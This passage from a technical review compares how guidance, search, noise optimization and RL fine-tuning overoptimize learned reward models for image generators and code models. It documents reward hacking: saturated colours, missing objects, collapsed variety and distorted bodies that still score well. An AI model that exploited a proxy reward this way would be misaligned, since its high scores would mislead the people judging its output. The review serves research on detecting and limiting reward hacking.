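The match to the prompt improves up to a scale of about 7 and then levels off. At that scale, all three models have higher CLIP scores than the real photographs, which average 30.6, so a higher CLIP score does not necessarily mean a more realistic image. FID is again U-shaped. SDXL, the newest of the three models, declines most sharply, and at a scale of 23 it does worse on all three measures than at a scale of 3.

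Much of the decline at high scales probably comes from using only eight steps. When Jiang and Ma repeated the test on the two older models with 32 steps at a scale of 23, ImageReward rose from −0.33 to 0.29 for SD 1.5 and from −0.09 to 0.47 for SD 2.1, and FID fell to about 73 for both. Large steps make the sampler inaccurate, and strong guidance seems to magnify the inaccuracy. SDXL's collapse may have largely the same cause, but they didn't run this check on it.

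Extra steps didn't restore variety. Jiang and Ma measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct pictures among 16 generated from one prompt. For SD 1.5 with eight steps, the score fell from 6.5 at a scale of 3 to 5.2 at 11, then rose to 5.7 at 23. The late rise is misleading, because bad distortions make pictures differ from one another without making their content more varied. With 32 steps, which removed many of the distortions, the score at 23 was only 4.5.

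### Reward models that favour strong guidance

ImageReward can also miss damage that is easy to see. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested SDXL with 50 steps in its main experiments and found that ImageReward, the CLIP score and HPSv2, another reward model trained on human preferences, all kept rising as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20. It includes four pictures of an astronaut on a horse that visibly deteriorate over this range while their HPSv2 scores rise from 31.5 to 32.6.

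One cause is that image reward models favour saturated colour, much as text reward models favour length. The study varied only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and ImageReward scores also did so for 14. People tend to like colourful pictures, so reward models trained on their choices can learn that more colour is always better.

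The bias depends on the reward model. PickScore, also trained on human choices, did not rise steadily with the guidance scale. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that PickScore gives higher scores to muted colours and dim lighting. In the same study, fine-tuning one of these models on HPSv2 made its pictures too bright and vivid.

Choosing the guidance scale that gives the best HPSv2 score is a mild form of optimization against HPSv2, even though raising the scale does not optimize it directly. The same applies to comparing sampling methods by their scores. *Guidance Matters* examined eight alternatives to ordinary guidance and found that most of them raise the effective guidance scale. One of them, CFG++, beat ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 on 83% of 3,200 prompts by HPSv2 score. Its win rate fell to 66% against ordinary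 guidance at a scale of 9.1, which matched its effective strength. The win rate of another method, which the team had designed to exploit the bias, fell from 67% to 47%.

### Where the saturated colours come from

Two studies from 2025 trace oversaturation to the low frequencies of the guidance signal. Low frequencies carry an image's layout and broad areas of colour, while high frequencies carry edges and texture. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (Sadat, Vontobel and colleagues, 2025) used a separate guidance scale for each. Raising only the low-frequency scale saturated the colours and reduced variety, but raising only the high-frequency scale improved detail and left variety almost unchanged.

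Using a lower guidance scale for low frequencies than for high ones improved FID on all six models tested. For EDM2-S, an ImageNet model, FID fell from 9.8 to 5.4, and recall, the share of the real pictures' variety that the generated ones cover, rose from 0.52 to 0.68. For SDXL, FID improved much less, from 25.2 to 24.6. Low-frequency guidance is also mostly responsible for making images match the prompt, so removing it entirely would lose much of the benefit of guidance.

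Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, found that images were still oversaturated after they removed all the high frequencies. They reduced the oversaturation by setting the low-frequency signal to zero in areas where it barely changed from one step to the next. Doing the same in rapidly changing areas did not reduce it.

The proposed explanation is that small pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prompt's influence adds 0.002 at each of 50 steps. At a guidance scale of 1, the total is 0.1, which gives a brightness of 0.6. At a scale of 5, the total is 0.5, and the pixel is pure white. Pushes that change direction tend to cancel out. This example is simplified, because the network receives the changed picture at each step and can respond to it. The evidence from removing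 parts of the signal consists mainly of example pictures.

Saturation doesn't fully explain the loss of quality. In Song and Lai's measurements, raising the scale from 5 to 15 increased saturation about equally in SD 2.1 (0.32 to 0.39) and SDXL (0.31 to 0.39), but FID rose much more for SDXL (91 to 113) than for SD 2.1 (37 to 40). Strong guidance therefore seems to damage SDXL's images in some other way as well.

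Image quality also depends on when guidance is applied, even at the same average scale. Jiang and Ma calculate that a constant scale gives the noisiest steps, which settle the layout and overall colour, about 200 times as much weight in their formula as the cleanest ones. They moved guidance towards the middle of the process while keeping the total the same. At a nominal scale of 23 with eight steps, this raised SDXL's ImageReward from −0.72 to 0.40 and lowered its FID from 105 to 75. Another schedule with the same total, which switched extra guidance off at the beginning and end, did worse than constant guidance, with an ImageReward of −1.14.

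## Do image models degrade more under search or under fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually degrades an image model more than search does under the same reward, mostly by making its pictures look alike. However, inference-time methods that follow the gradient of the reward instead of choosing among pictures can do as much damage as training. All of these methods optimize a score from a separate model, such as ImageReward or HPSv2, whereas guidance only strengthens the prompt's influence.

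### Searching for a good starting noise

If a sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, that noise determines the picture, so searching over pictures means searching over starting noises. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest such search on SiT-XL, a diffusion model that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. They drew many random noises, generated a picture from each and kept the one that a verifier scored highest, which is best-of-n sampling. One verifier was a classifier built on CLIP, and another was built on DINO, a network that learns image features without labels. Each measured how strongly a picture resembled the requested class.

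As the number of candidates grew, the Inception score rose, but the selected pictures lost variety and eventually collapsed towards a few kinds. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. A verifier that scores one picture at a time cannot reward variety. Suppose it gives its highest scores to close-ups of a dog's face, which make up 5% of the model's pictures of that breed. Best-of-16 then returns a close-up 56% of the time, and best-of-96 returns one 99% of the time. Each close-up may be a good picture, so the loss of variety is visible only when many selected pictures are viewed together.

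Ma and colleagues also attribute the loss of variety to the search method, because random search can pick from the whole space of noises. They tried two methods that move in smaller steps. Zero-order search starts from one random noise, tries several others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the one that gives the best picture, and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise to several half-finished pictures, denoises each a little further than before, and keeps the most promising. On ImageNet, both methods still raised the Inception score and lost less variety than random search.

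For text prompts, the team used FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger model, and the 200 prompts of a benchmark called DrawBench. Random search chose among 96 candidates per prompt. Besides CLIP and ImageReward, the verifiers included the aesthetic score, which comes from a small network that predicts how visually appealing people will find a picture and ignores the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that took no part in the selection, graded the results from 0 to 100:

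| Score used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting pictures for either attractiveness or match to the prompt slightly reduced the other. But the Gemini grade rose in every case, so 96 candidates weren't enough to make the pictures worse overall. The trade-off was clearer on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the requested colours, shapes and positions. There, choosing among 64 candidates by aesthetic score lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

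The local methods showed no advantage on DrawBench. Random search had the highest Gemini grade with every verifier, and its verifier scores were at least as high as theirs. The team generated only one picture per prompt, which can't reveal a loss of variety, so this doesn't contradict the ImageNet result. The DrawBench results suggest that local search preserves variety partly by optimizing less for the same compute.

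### Following the gradient to a better noise

Best-of-n finds a good starting noise only by chance. Most image reward models are neural networks, so a search can also use the reward's gradient to repeatedly adjust the noise and raise the score, while the image model's weights stay fixed. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) did this for models that generate a picture in a single step, because calculating gradients through dozens of denoising steps is slow and unstable. Fifty rounds of optimization took 20 to 50 seconds per picture.

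They argue that a well-calibrated model with frozen weights should not show reward hacking as long as the noise stays near its usual distribution. To keep it there, they add the following term to the reward, with $\varepsilon$ for the noise and $d$ for the number of values in it:

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2.$$

ReNO optimizes an image model's initial noise against reward models, with a regularization term that is largest when the $d$-dimensional noise has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, about the length of a typical random draw. It also limits the number of optimization rounds and combines four reward models, since a single one is easier to exploit. Optimizing SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, for the CLIP score alone lowered its aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48, whereas optimizing for all four reward models together raised it to 5.70.

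The results support the method, though not necessarily the argument. People preferred the optimized pictures to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones 77% of the time. Variety also increased, as the average similarity between pictures from 50 starting noises, measured with DINO features, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. When the reward for a picture of a car was "as blue as possible" or "as red as possible", the car changed colour first and then the background, but the picture didn't turn into a plain block of colour.

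*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results with another method, direct noise optimization (DNO). The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 denoising steps, and DNO adjusted both the starting noise and the fresh noise at every step. DNO includes a penalty meant to keep the noise looking random. Optimizing the aesthetic score for a prompt asking for a fly produced an attractive picture with no fly in it. Rewarding darkness made the pictures almost completely black, and a white cat from the prompt disappeared.

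Over 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred DNO's picture to the unoptimized one only 42% of the time. Best-of-30, 40 and 50 reached average scores of 6.04, 6.08 and 6.11. If scores for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, each of these averages implies a standard deviation of about 0.33, so DNO's gain is about 11 standard deviations. Under the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from earlier, that gain requires a KL divergence of at least 62 nats, compared with 2.9 nats for best-of-50, so best-of-n would not come close to it with any practical number of samples.

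Zhai and colleagues conclude that controlling the noise isn't enough, and they prove that two nearby noises can lead to very different distributions of images. Their proof uses a toy process that starts from a number $z$ and, at every step, multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After many steps with $\theta > 1$, the KL divergence between the results of two starting values approaches

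$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.5 nats for $\theta = 10$ and 50 nats for $\theta = 100$. No single limit on the distance between noises keeps the results close for every $\theta$. But a trained model's weights are fixed, and for any fixed $\theta$ a small enough distance keeps the results close.

The theorem also doesn't quite address Eyring and colleagues' argument. Their penalty favors noise that looks like a typical random draw, whether or not it is close to the starting noise. A fresh random draw is far from the starting noise but still gives an ordinary picture.

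A different objection seems stronger. Average reward can rise only if the optimized noises, taken over many random starts, leave their usual distribution. If they followed it, the frozen model would turn them into its usual distribution of pictures, with the usual average reward. More generally, the KL divergence between optimized and ordinary pictures can't exceed the KL divergence between optimized and ordinary noises. The penalty in ReNO allows the noise to leave its usual distribution because it depends only on the noise's length. A noise in which every value is 1 has length $\sqrt d$, almost exactly what the penalty favours, but looks nothing like a random draw. Eyring and colleagues suspect that their optimization adds structure to the noise.

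ReNO's good results are therefore probably due more to its other precautions. It adjusts one noise vector instead of a hundred, stops after 50 rounds and optimizes for four reward models at once. Zhai and colleagues found that DNO's aesthetic score kept growing as they added denoising steps, each of which gives the optimizer another noise vector to adjust.

MIRA, Zhai and colleagues' method, penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 56% of the time on SDXL. They preferred MIRA's images to ReNO's 63% of the time on a one-step version of SDXL. Part of MIRA's protection against overoptimization comes from optimizing less. Its average aesthetic score was 5.65, well below what best-of-30 achieved with less than a fifth of the computing time.

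### Changing the weights

DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a diffusion model with reinforcement learning. It treats each denoising step as an action and scores the finished picture $x_0$. With $c$ for the prompt and $\theta$ now standing for the model's weights, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\hat r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

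In practice, the method subtracts an average reward so that it reinforces only the steps that lead to better-than-average results, as in PPO. It uses only the reward model's output, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, such as how well a picture compresses.

DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, and the similar AlignProp work backwards through the reward model and some or all of the denoising steps to calculate the reward's gradient, which shows how changing the model's weights would alter a picture's score. DNO also uses the reward's gradient, but DRaFT and AlignProp use it to change the model's weights, which affects its output for every prompt. The gradient makes learning efficient because it shows which changes would raise each picture's score. It should also make the reward model's errors easier to find, because it points towards them as well as towards real improvements.

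Ma and colleagues cite a finding by Clark and colleagues that long fine-tuning on the aesthetic or CLIP score can collapse a model onto a single kind of high-scoring picture. They argue that search avoids this because it leaves the model's learned behaviour unchanged. Each picture chosen by best-of-n is still one that the unchanged model generated, but their ImageNet results show that the set of chosen pictures can still collapse.

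In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B with different rewards in separate runs. The model produces images token by token, as a language model produces text, so the results may not carry over exactly to diffusion models. One run used HPS, the human preference score behind HPSv2. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether the requested objects were present. A third used a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the object detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

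Each reward improved its own kind of metric at the expense of others. Optimizing for HPS also raised the aesthetic score but made the pictures match their prompts less well. Optimizing for either prompt-matching reward lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures image quality. PickScore, VQAScore (which tests the match to the prompt by asking a model questions) and UnifiedReward (which covers both quality and match) did not improve consistently in any run. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier but smaller gains.

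Optimizing for HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, while optimizing for the object detector or the fine-tuned judge produced simple scenes centred on one or two objects. Every run also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Although the falling metrics show narrow optimization, the trained models weren't worse overall on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. Janus-Pro-1B's realism score rose from 0.36 before training to between 0.41 and 0.48 afterwards, depending on the reward. Its scores for consistency with the prompt and for aesthetics also rose in every run. The model was a weak starting point, so it could improve in general while learning to exploit each reward.

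### Search and training under the same reward

*MIRA* tests both search and fine-tuned models, all optimized for the aesthetic score on the same 45 animal prompts. D3PO is a version of DPO for diffusion models. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a method's image to an unoptimized one.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP score (held out) | Preferred to unoptimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, training | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
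| D3PO, training | 6.03 | 23.3 | 53% |
| Best-of-50 | 6.0–6.1 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO, noise optimization | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA, noise optimization | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

D3PO and best-of-50 reached about the same aesthetic score, and best-of-50 matched the prompt slightly better. Best-of-50's lead with the GPT-4o judge is only one prompt out of 45, which is meaningless when each percentage is uncertain by about seven points. GPT-4o also had instructions to avoid vivid colours and heavy sharpening, which counts against DNO in particular. DDPO's aesthetic score had risen by only 0.26 points, so this comparison is weak evidence of what happens when training goes much further.

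Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, made a stronger comparison. Their method, DAS, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps several unfinished pictures, called particles, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture from the noisy one $x_t$, and the reward model scores the prediction as $\hat r(x_t)$. DAS samples unfinished pictures approximately in proportion to

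$$p_t(x_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_t}{\alpha}\,\hat r(x_t)\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the original model's distribution at that step and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in exponential tilting. The number $\lambda_t$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, which Kim and colleagues call tempering. Early predictions of the finished picture are unreliable, so their scores should count for little. By the end $\lambda_t$ is 1, and the target is the exact tilted distribution. DAS also uses the gradient of $\hat r$ to push each particle towards higher scores, so it is more than a way to choose among the model's ordinary pictures.

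Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and optimized either the aesthetic score or PickScore, with HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out metrics. The fine-tuning methods, DDPO and AlignProp, generally reached high target scores but did poorly on the held-out metrics and on variety. Adding a KL penalty did not fix this for AlignProp. Simpler reward guidance methods, which follow the gradient without resampling, kept their variety but barely raised the target score. DAS, which does resample, matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models on the target while staying close to the guidance methods on the held-out metrics and variety. With PickScore as the target, it beat them on every metric.

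The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute from the answers. SEIKO, the fine-tuning method, backpropagates through the substitute, while DAS uses it to guide sampling. The experiment tested each method with two kinds of substitute, a linear model with a bonus for uncertainty and an ensemble of models. In the table, larger distances between pictures mean more variety.

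| Method and substitute | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) | Distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, linear | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| SEIKO, ensemble | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| DAS, linear | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| DAS, ensemble | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

At nearly the same target score, fine-tuning scored more than 1.5 points lower on ImageReward than search and produced less varied pictures. By another measure of variety, the entropy of the pictures' CLIP features, the two ensemble versions were about equal (40.4 and 40.6). The methods also didn't optimize exactly the same proxy, because each learned its proxy from its own pictures. When a fine-tuned model has lost variety, its new scores are for similar pictures and give less information about where the proxy is wrong, which probably widened the gap.

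DAS also shows that running at inference time isn't enough to prevent overoptimization. Without tempering, it scored low on ImageReward even with 32 particles, while with tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both aesthetics and ImageReward. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely, but this limit doesn't apply to DAS, because the gradient can move particles to images the original model would hardly ever generate. Kim and colleagues also found that tempering kept the unfinished images closer to realistic ones.

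Zhai and colleagues provide an outside check on DAS by comparing it with MIRA. When both methods had equal computing time and targeted the aesthetic score, GPT-4o preferred DAS with 8 particles for 62% of prompts. It preferred DAS only 20% of the time when the reward was brightness and 22% when the reward was darkness.

*Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Denker, Padhy and colleagues, 2025) compared selection with several kinds of training, again on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but with ImageReward as the proxy. The inference-time methods included best-of-6 and Feynman-Kac steering with six particles, which belongs to the same family as DAS. Among the training methods, DPOK uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and Adjoint Matching uses the reward's gradient. Relative trajectory balance (RTB) and the paper's own importance fine-tuning target the tilted distribution without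 that gradient.

The table gives the average reward over 100 pictures for each prompt, followed by their diversity, which is one minus the similarity of their CLIP features.

| Method | "A green colored rabbit" | "Two roses in a vase" | "Two dogs in the park" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.21 / 0.154 | 1.13 / 0.108 | 0.52 / 0.193 |
| Best-of-6 | 1.33 / 0.149 | 1.62 / 0.121 | 0.97 / 0.161 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 1.21 / 0.147 | 1.65 / 0.108 | 0.99 / 0.139 |
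| DPOK | 1.62 / 0.065 | 1.59 / 0.106 | 1.01 / 0.144 |
| RTB | 1.44 / 0.092 | 1.50 / 0.127 | 1.06 / 0.174 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1.71 / 0.050 | 1.50 / 0.088 | 1.33 / 0.132 |
| Importance fine-tuning | 1.46 / 0.051 | 1.53 / 0.077 | 1.01 / 0.120 |

For the green rabbit prompt, all four training methods achieved higher rewards than the two selection methods but lost 40% to 68% of the original diversity, compared with 5% or less for selection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails on this prompt, so some of the lost diversity presumably consisted of wrong pictures, such as rabbits of other colours. But that can't explain the whole difference, because best-of-6 had far more diversity than RTB and only a slightly lower reward.

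The divide is less clear for the other prompts. For the roses, both selection methods achieved higher rewards than every trained model. For the dogs, RTB achieved a higher reward and more diverse pictures than either selection method. RTB's figures for the rabbit prompt may be a copying error, because Denker and colleagues report identical results for a lighter version of Adjoint Matching. The comparison also has no held-out metric, so it shows how much variety each method lost but not whether ImageReward overstated the quality of the pictures.

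The team noticed that the fine-tuned model could produce oversaturated pictures at the usual guidance scale of 7.5. A lower scale made them look more natural, presumably because training had already strengthened some of what guidance amplifies.

Denker and colleagues ran a somewhat more realistic experiment on handwritten digits. They rewarded pictures that a classifier recognized as a requested digit, and calculated FID from the same classifier's features. Averaged over five digits, classifier guidance produced the right digit 99.9% of the time with an FID of 25, compared with 93.5% and an FID of 41 for conventional online fine-tuning, and 94.6% and an FID of 32 for importance fine-tuning. Guidance beat online fine-tuning on both measures for every digit, although both methods follow the reward's gradient. The model was tiny, and because FID was based on the reward classifier, it could miss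 some of the errors that the optimizers exploited.

### Is the reward or the objective to blame?

Eyring and colleagues treat reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward models, but optimizing expected reward can destroy variety even if the reward is perfect. Suppose a model draws cats equally often as photographs, watercolours and sketches, and people's true ratings are 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8. Without a KL penalty, the model maximizes expected reward by always producing photographs. This raises the average rating by 0.1 points but eliminates two of the three styles.

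Exponential tilting with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce 67% photographs, 24% watercolours and 9% sketches. Best-of-16 would return a photograph 99.8% of the time, because it selects the highest score however small its lead. Real scores vary within each style, which would soften this effect, but the example shows that the loss of variety in verifier hacking doesn't require any error in the verifier.

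Training with a KL penalty often reduces variety even when the tilted distribution keeps all three styles, and Kim and colleagues explain why. Optimizing the penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the trained model to the tilted distribution, and the divergence in this direction penalizes missing alternatives only lightly. If the tilted distribution consists of two equally likely groups of pictures and the model produces only one of them, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by only 0.07 points. Once the model stops producing the other group, training has no examples from which to relearn it.

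They demonstrated the problem with points on a plane instead of images. The original distribution had several clusters, and a simple formula defined the reward, so there was no reward model with errors to exploit. Reinforcement learning and backpropagation still missed some of the clusters in the tilted distribution, while sequential Monte Carlo found them all. The exact optimum would have included every cluster, so the failure came from how training approaches it. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes overoptimization in fine-tuning to the same tendency and to unreliable gradients from the reward model.

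Pictures with a missing fly or a body with a bear's head score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, so neither explanation based on the objective accounts for these errors. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models detect structural errors, using 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such an error. HPS gave the picture without the error the higher score in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic score did so in 42%, so neither was much use for detecting these errors. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing reward models, at 68% with ties counting half.

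When Hong and colleagues added a reward for the absence of visible errors to the HPS run, its realism score on WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. They didn't report whether the pictures became more varied. A newer paper, *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, reports that existing fine-tuning methods still produce pictures that score high but look unnatural and are less diverse.

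## What happens when the two are combined?

The damage from RL could come from changing a model's weights at all, or from how strongly training optimizes the reward. Training a model to imitate best-of-n helps separate these explanations, because it changes the weights but targets a distribution that selection alone could produce. The trained model also needs only one sample per prompt instead of n.

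### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws eight answers to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. The obvious way to imitate best-of-8 is to train the model to reproduce the best answers, but this barely improved on the reference model in their experiments. They therefore added an objective that also uses the worst answers. With $y_{(n)}$ for the best of n answers and $y_{(1)}$ for the worst, they prove that

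$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y_{(n)}\mid x)}{\pi^{(n)}(y_{(1)}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{(n)}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{(1)}\mid x)}\right] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k,$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n distribution. For n = 8, the right-hand side is about 18 nats. Training pushes the model's own gap between the two answers towards this number. On its own, this objective has a loophole. The model can make both answers less likely, as long as the worst one loses more, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Training on the best answers at the same time closes the loophole.

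Best-of-8 beats a fresh reference answer 88.9% of the time if no scores tie. In the team's dialogue examples, the BoNBoN model, whose answers stayed close to their usual length, had a win rate of about 85%. It had a better trade-off between win rate and drift than the DPO and IPO models, even those trained on the same best and worst answers. Changing the weights therefore doesn't have to cause much drift, and the training objective matters a great deal.

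However, the reward model that ranked the training answers also scored the results, so the experiment shows how much length changed but not whether the trained model exploited the reward. A model that imitated best-of-8 perfectly would reproduce whatever errors best-of-8 selects, and would make no answer more than eight times as likely as the original model does. A real network only approximates that distribution, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it.

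*BOND* (2024) repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-n sampling from an anchor model, which is updated as training continues. In the version that *Faster WIND* (2024) describes, the anchor's weights are a moving average of the model's weights.

Repeatedly distilling best-of-n into a model compounds the optimization. Choosing the best of four answers, each already the best of four, amounts to best-of-16. If each round of distillation were exact, ten rounds would amount to about best-of-1,000,000, with a KL divergence of 12.9 nats, even though no round compares more than four answers. Distillation can therefore optimize far harder than any practical best-of-n. *BOND* reports more reward for a given KL divergence than standard RL, but that doesn't show which method exploits the reward model less.

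### Training search results into an image model

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* applies a similar idea to images. Its method, DAV, alternates between search and training. During search, the current model generates several candidates for each denoising step, using the reward's gradient if available, and the search favours candidates whose predicted final image scores well. During training, the model learns to reproduce the denoising paths that the search found.

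Training on these paths minimizes the KL divergence from the search results to the model, the opposite direction from KL-penalized RL. In DAV's direction, the penalty for leaving out a group of good pictures has no upper limit, so training strongly discourages the model from dropping any group.

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts, with the aesthetic score as the reward. The figures below average three runs, and DDPO and DRaFT are shown just before they collapsed:

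| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) | Distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO, training | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT, training | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS, search | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| DAV with KL penalty, training | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DAV, training | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAV with KL penalty, training and search | 8.66 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
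| DAV, training and search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO and DRaFT had lost most of their ImageReward, while DAV with a KL penalty did as well as search. DDPO's ImageReward varied widely between runs (standard deviation 1.01), so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a model can apparently be trained on the results of search without the loss of ImageReward that other training methods cause at a similar aesthetic score. It still loses some variety, as did every trained model in the table.

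DAV also depends on repeating the search with the updated model. When the team kept training on search results from the original model instead, the aesthetic score didn't rise.

The team also designed DNA sequences that increase gene activity. They trained two activity predictors on separate data, optimized against one and used the other only for evaluation. DAV had the best trade-off between activity and diversity, so its advantage isn't limited to a single reward model for images.

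### What selection adds to a model trained with RL

RL can reduce the benefit of drawing many samples even when the reward is correct. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO to solve programming problems, rewarding each program for the share of unit tests it passed. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the chance that a single program was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%. But the chance that at least one of 128 programs was correct (pass@128) fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

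A program counts as correct if it passes the tests, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the fall. The trained model's programs had become less varied. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 16% to 30%, but with 128 attempts it falls from 96% to 56%, because an attempt at the harder problem now almost never succeeds.

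Bagirov and colleagues instead trained the model to maximize max@k, the expected reward of the best of k samples. For n programs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, each program gets credit for the best result in every group of k that includes it:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{\substack{|I|=k\\ i\in I}}\ \max_{j\in I} r_j.$$

If four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests and k = 2, their credits are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50, which average 0.35. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the program that passes half the tests, because its score is above average. Under max@k its credit is slightly below average, so training discourages it a little. A program that fails every test also gets the same credit as one that passes 20%, which makes unusual attempts less risky.

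GRPO reuses each batch for several updates, so the programs come from a slightly older version of the model. The team's main technical contribution is an approximate correction for this. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed, after one pass through the training data:

| Training | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
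|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary RL | 40.1 | 70.1 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| max@k | 37.0 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 61.6 |

Training for max@k gained about a point over ordinary RL at 128 samples but lost some accuracy with one sample. The gain was larger on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, where max@k training raised the best-of-128 result from 61.9% to 71.0% and the next best method reached 67.3%. But ordinary RL doesn't always reduce the benefit of selection. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the best-of-128 result, which reached 62.7% after four passes through the data, higher than the result of max@k training after one pass.

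### Loss of variety and exploitation of the reward

Selection with a learned verifier can fail because the samples contain no good answer or because the verifier chooses a bad one. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested training methods for both problems on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. These methods train the model to improve the answer that best-of-n selects, rather than the typical answer.

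One version assumes an exact checker and learns only from correct answers. If the model fails a problem with probability $p$, each correct answer that best-of-n selects has weight

$$\frac{N\,p^{N-1}(1-p)}{1-p^N}.$$

With N = 32, this is 0.85 for a problem that the model fails 99% of the time, 0.40 for one it fails 95% of the time, and practically zero for one it fails half the time. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost certainly solve it in 32 attempts, so further training on it would be wasted. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, this version raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 59.8%. A related version raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%.

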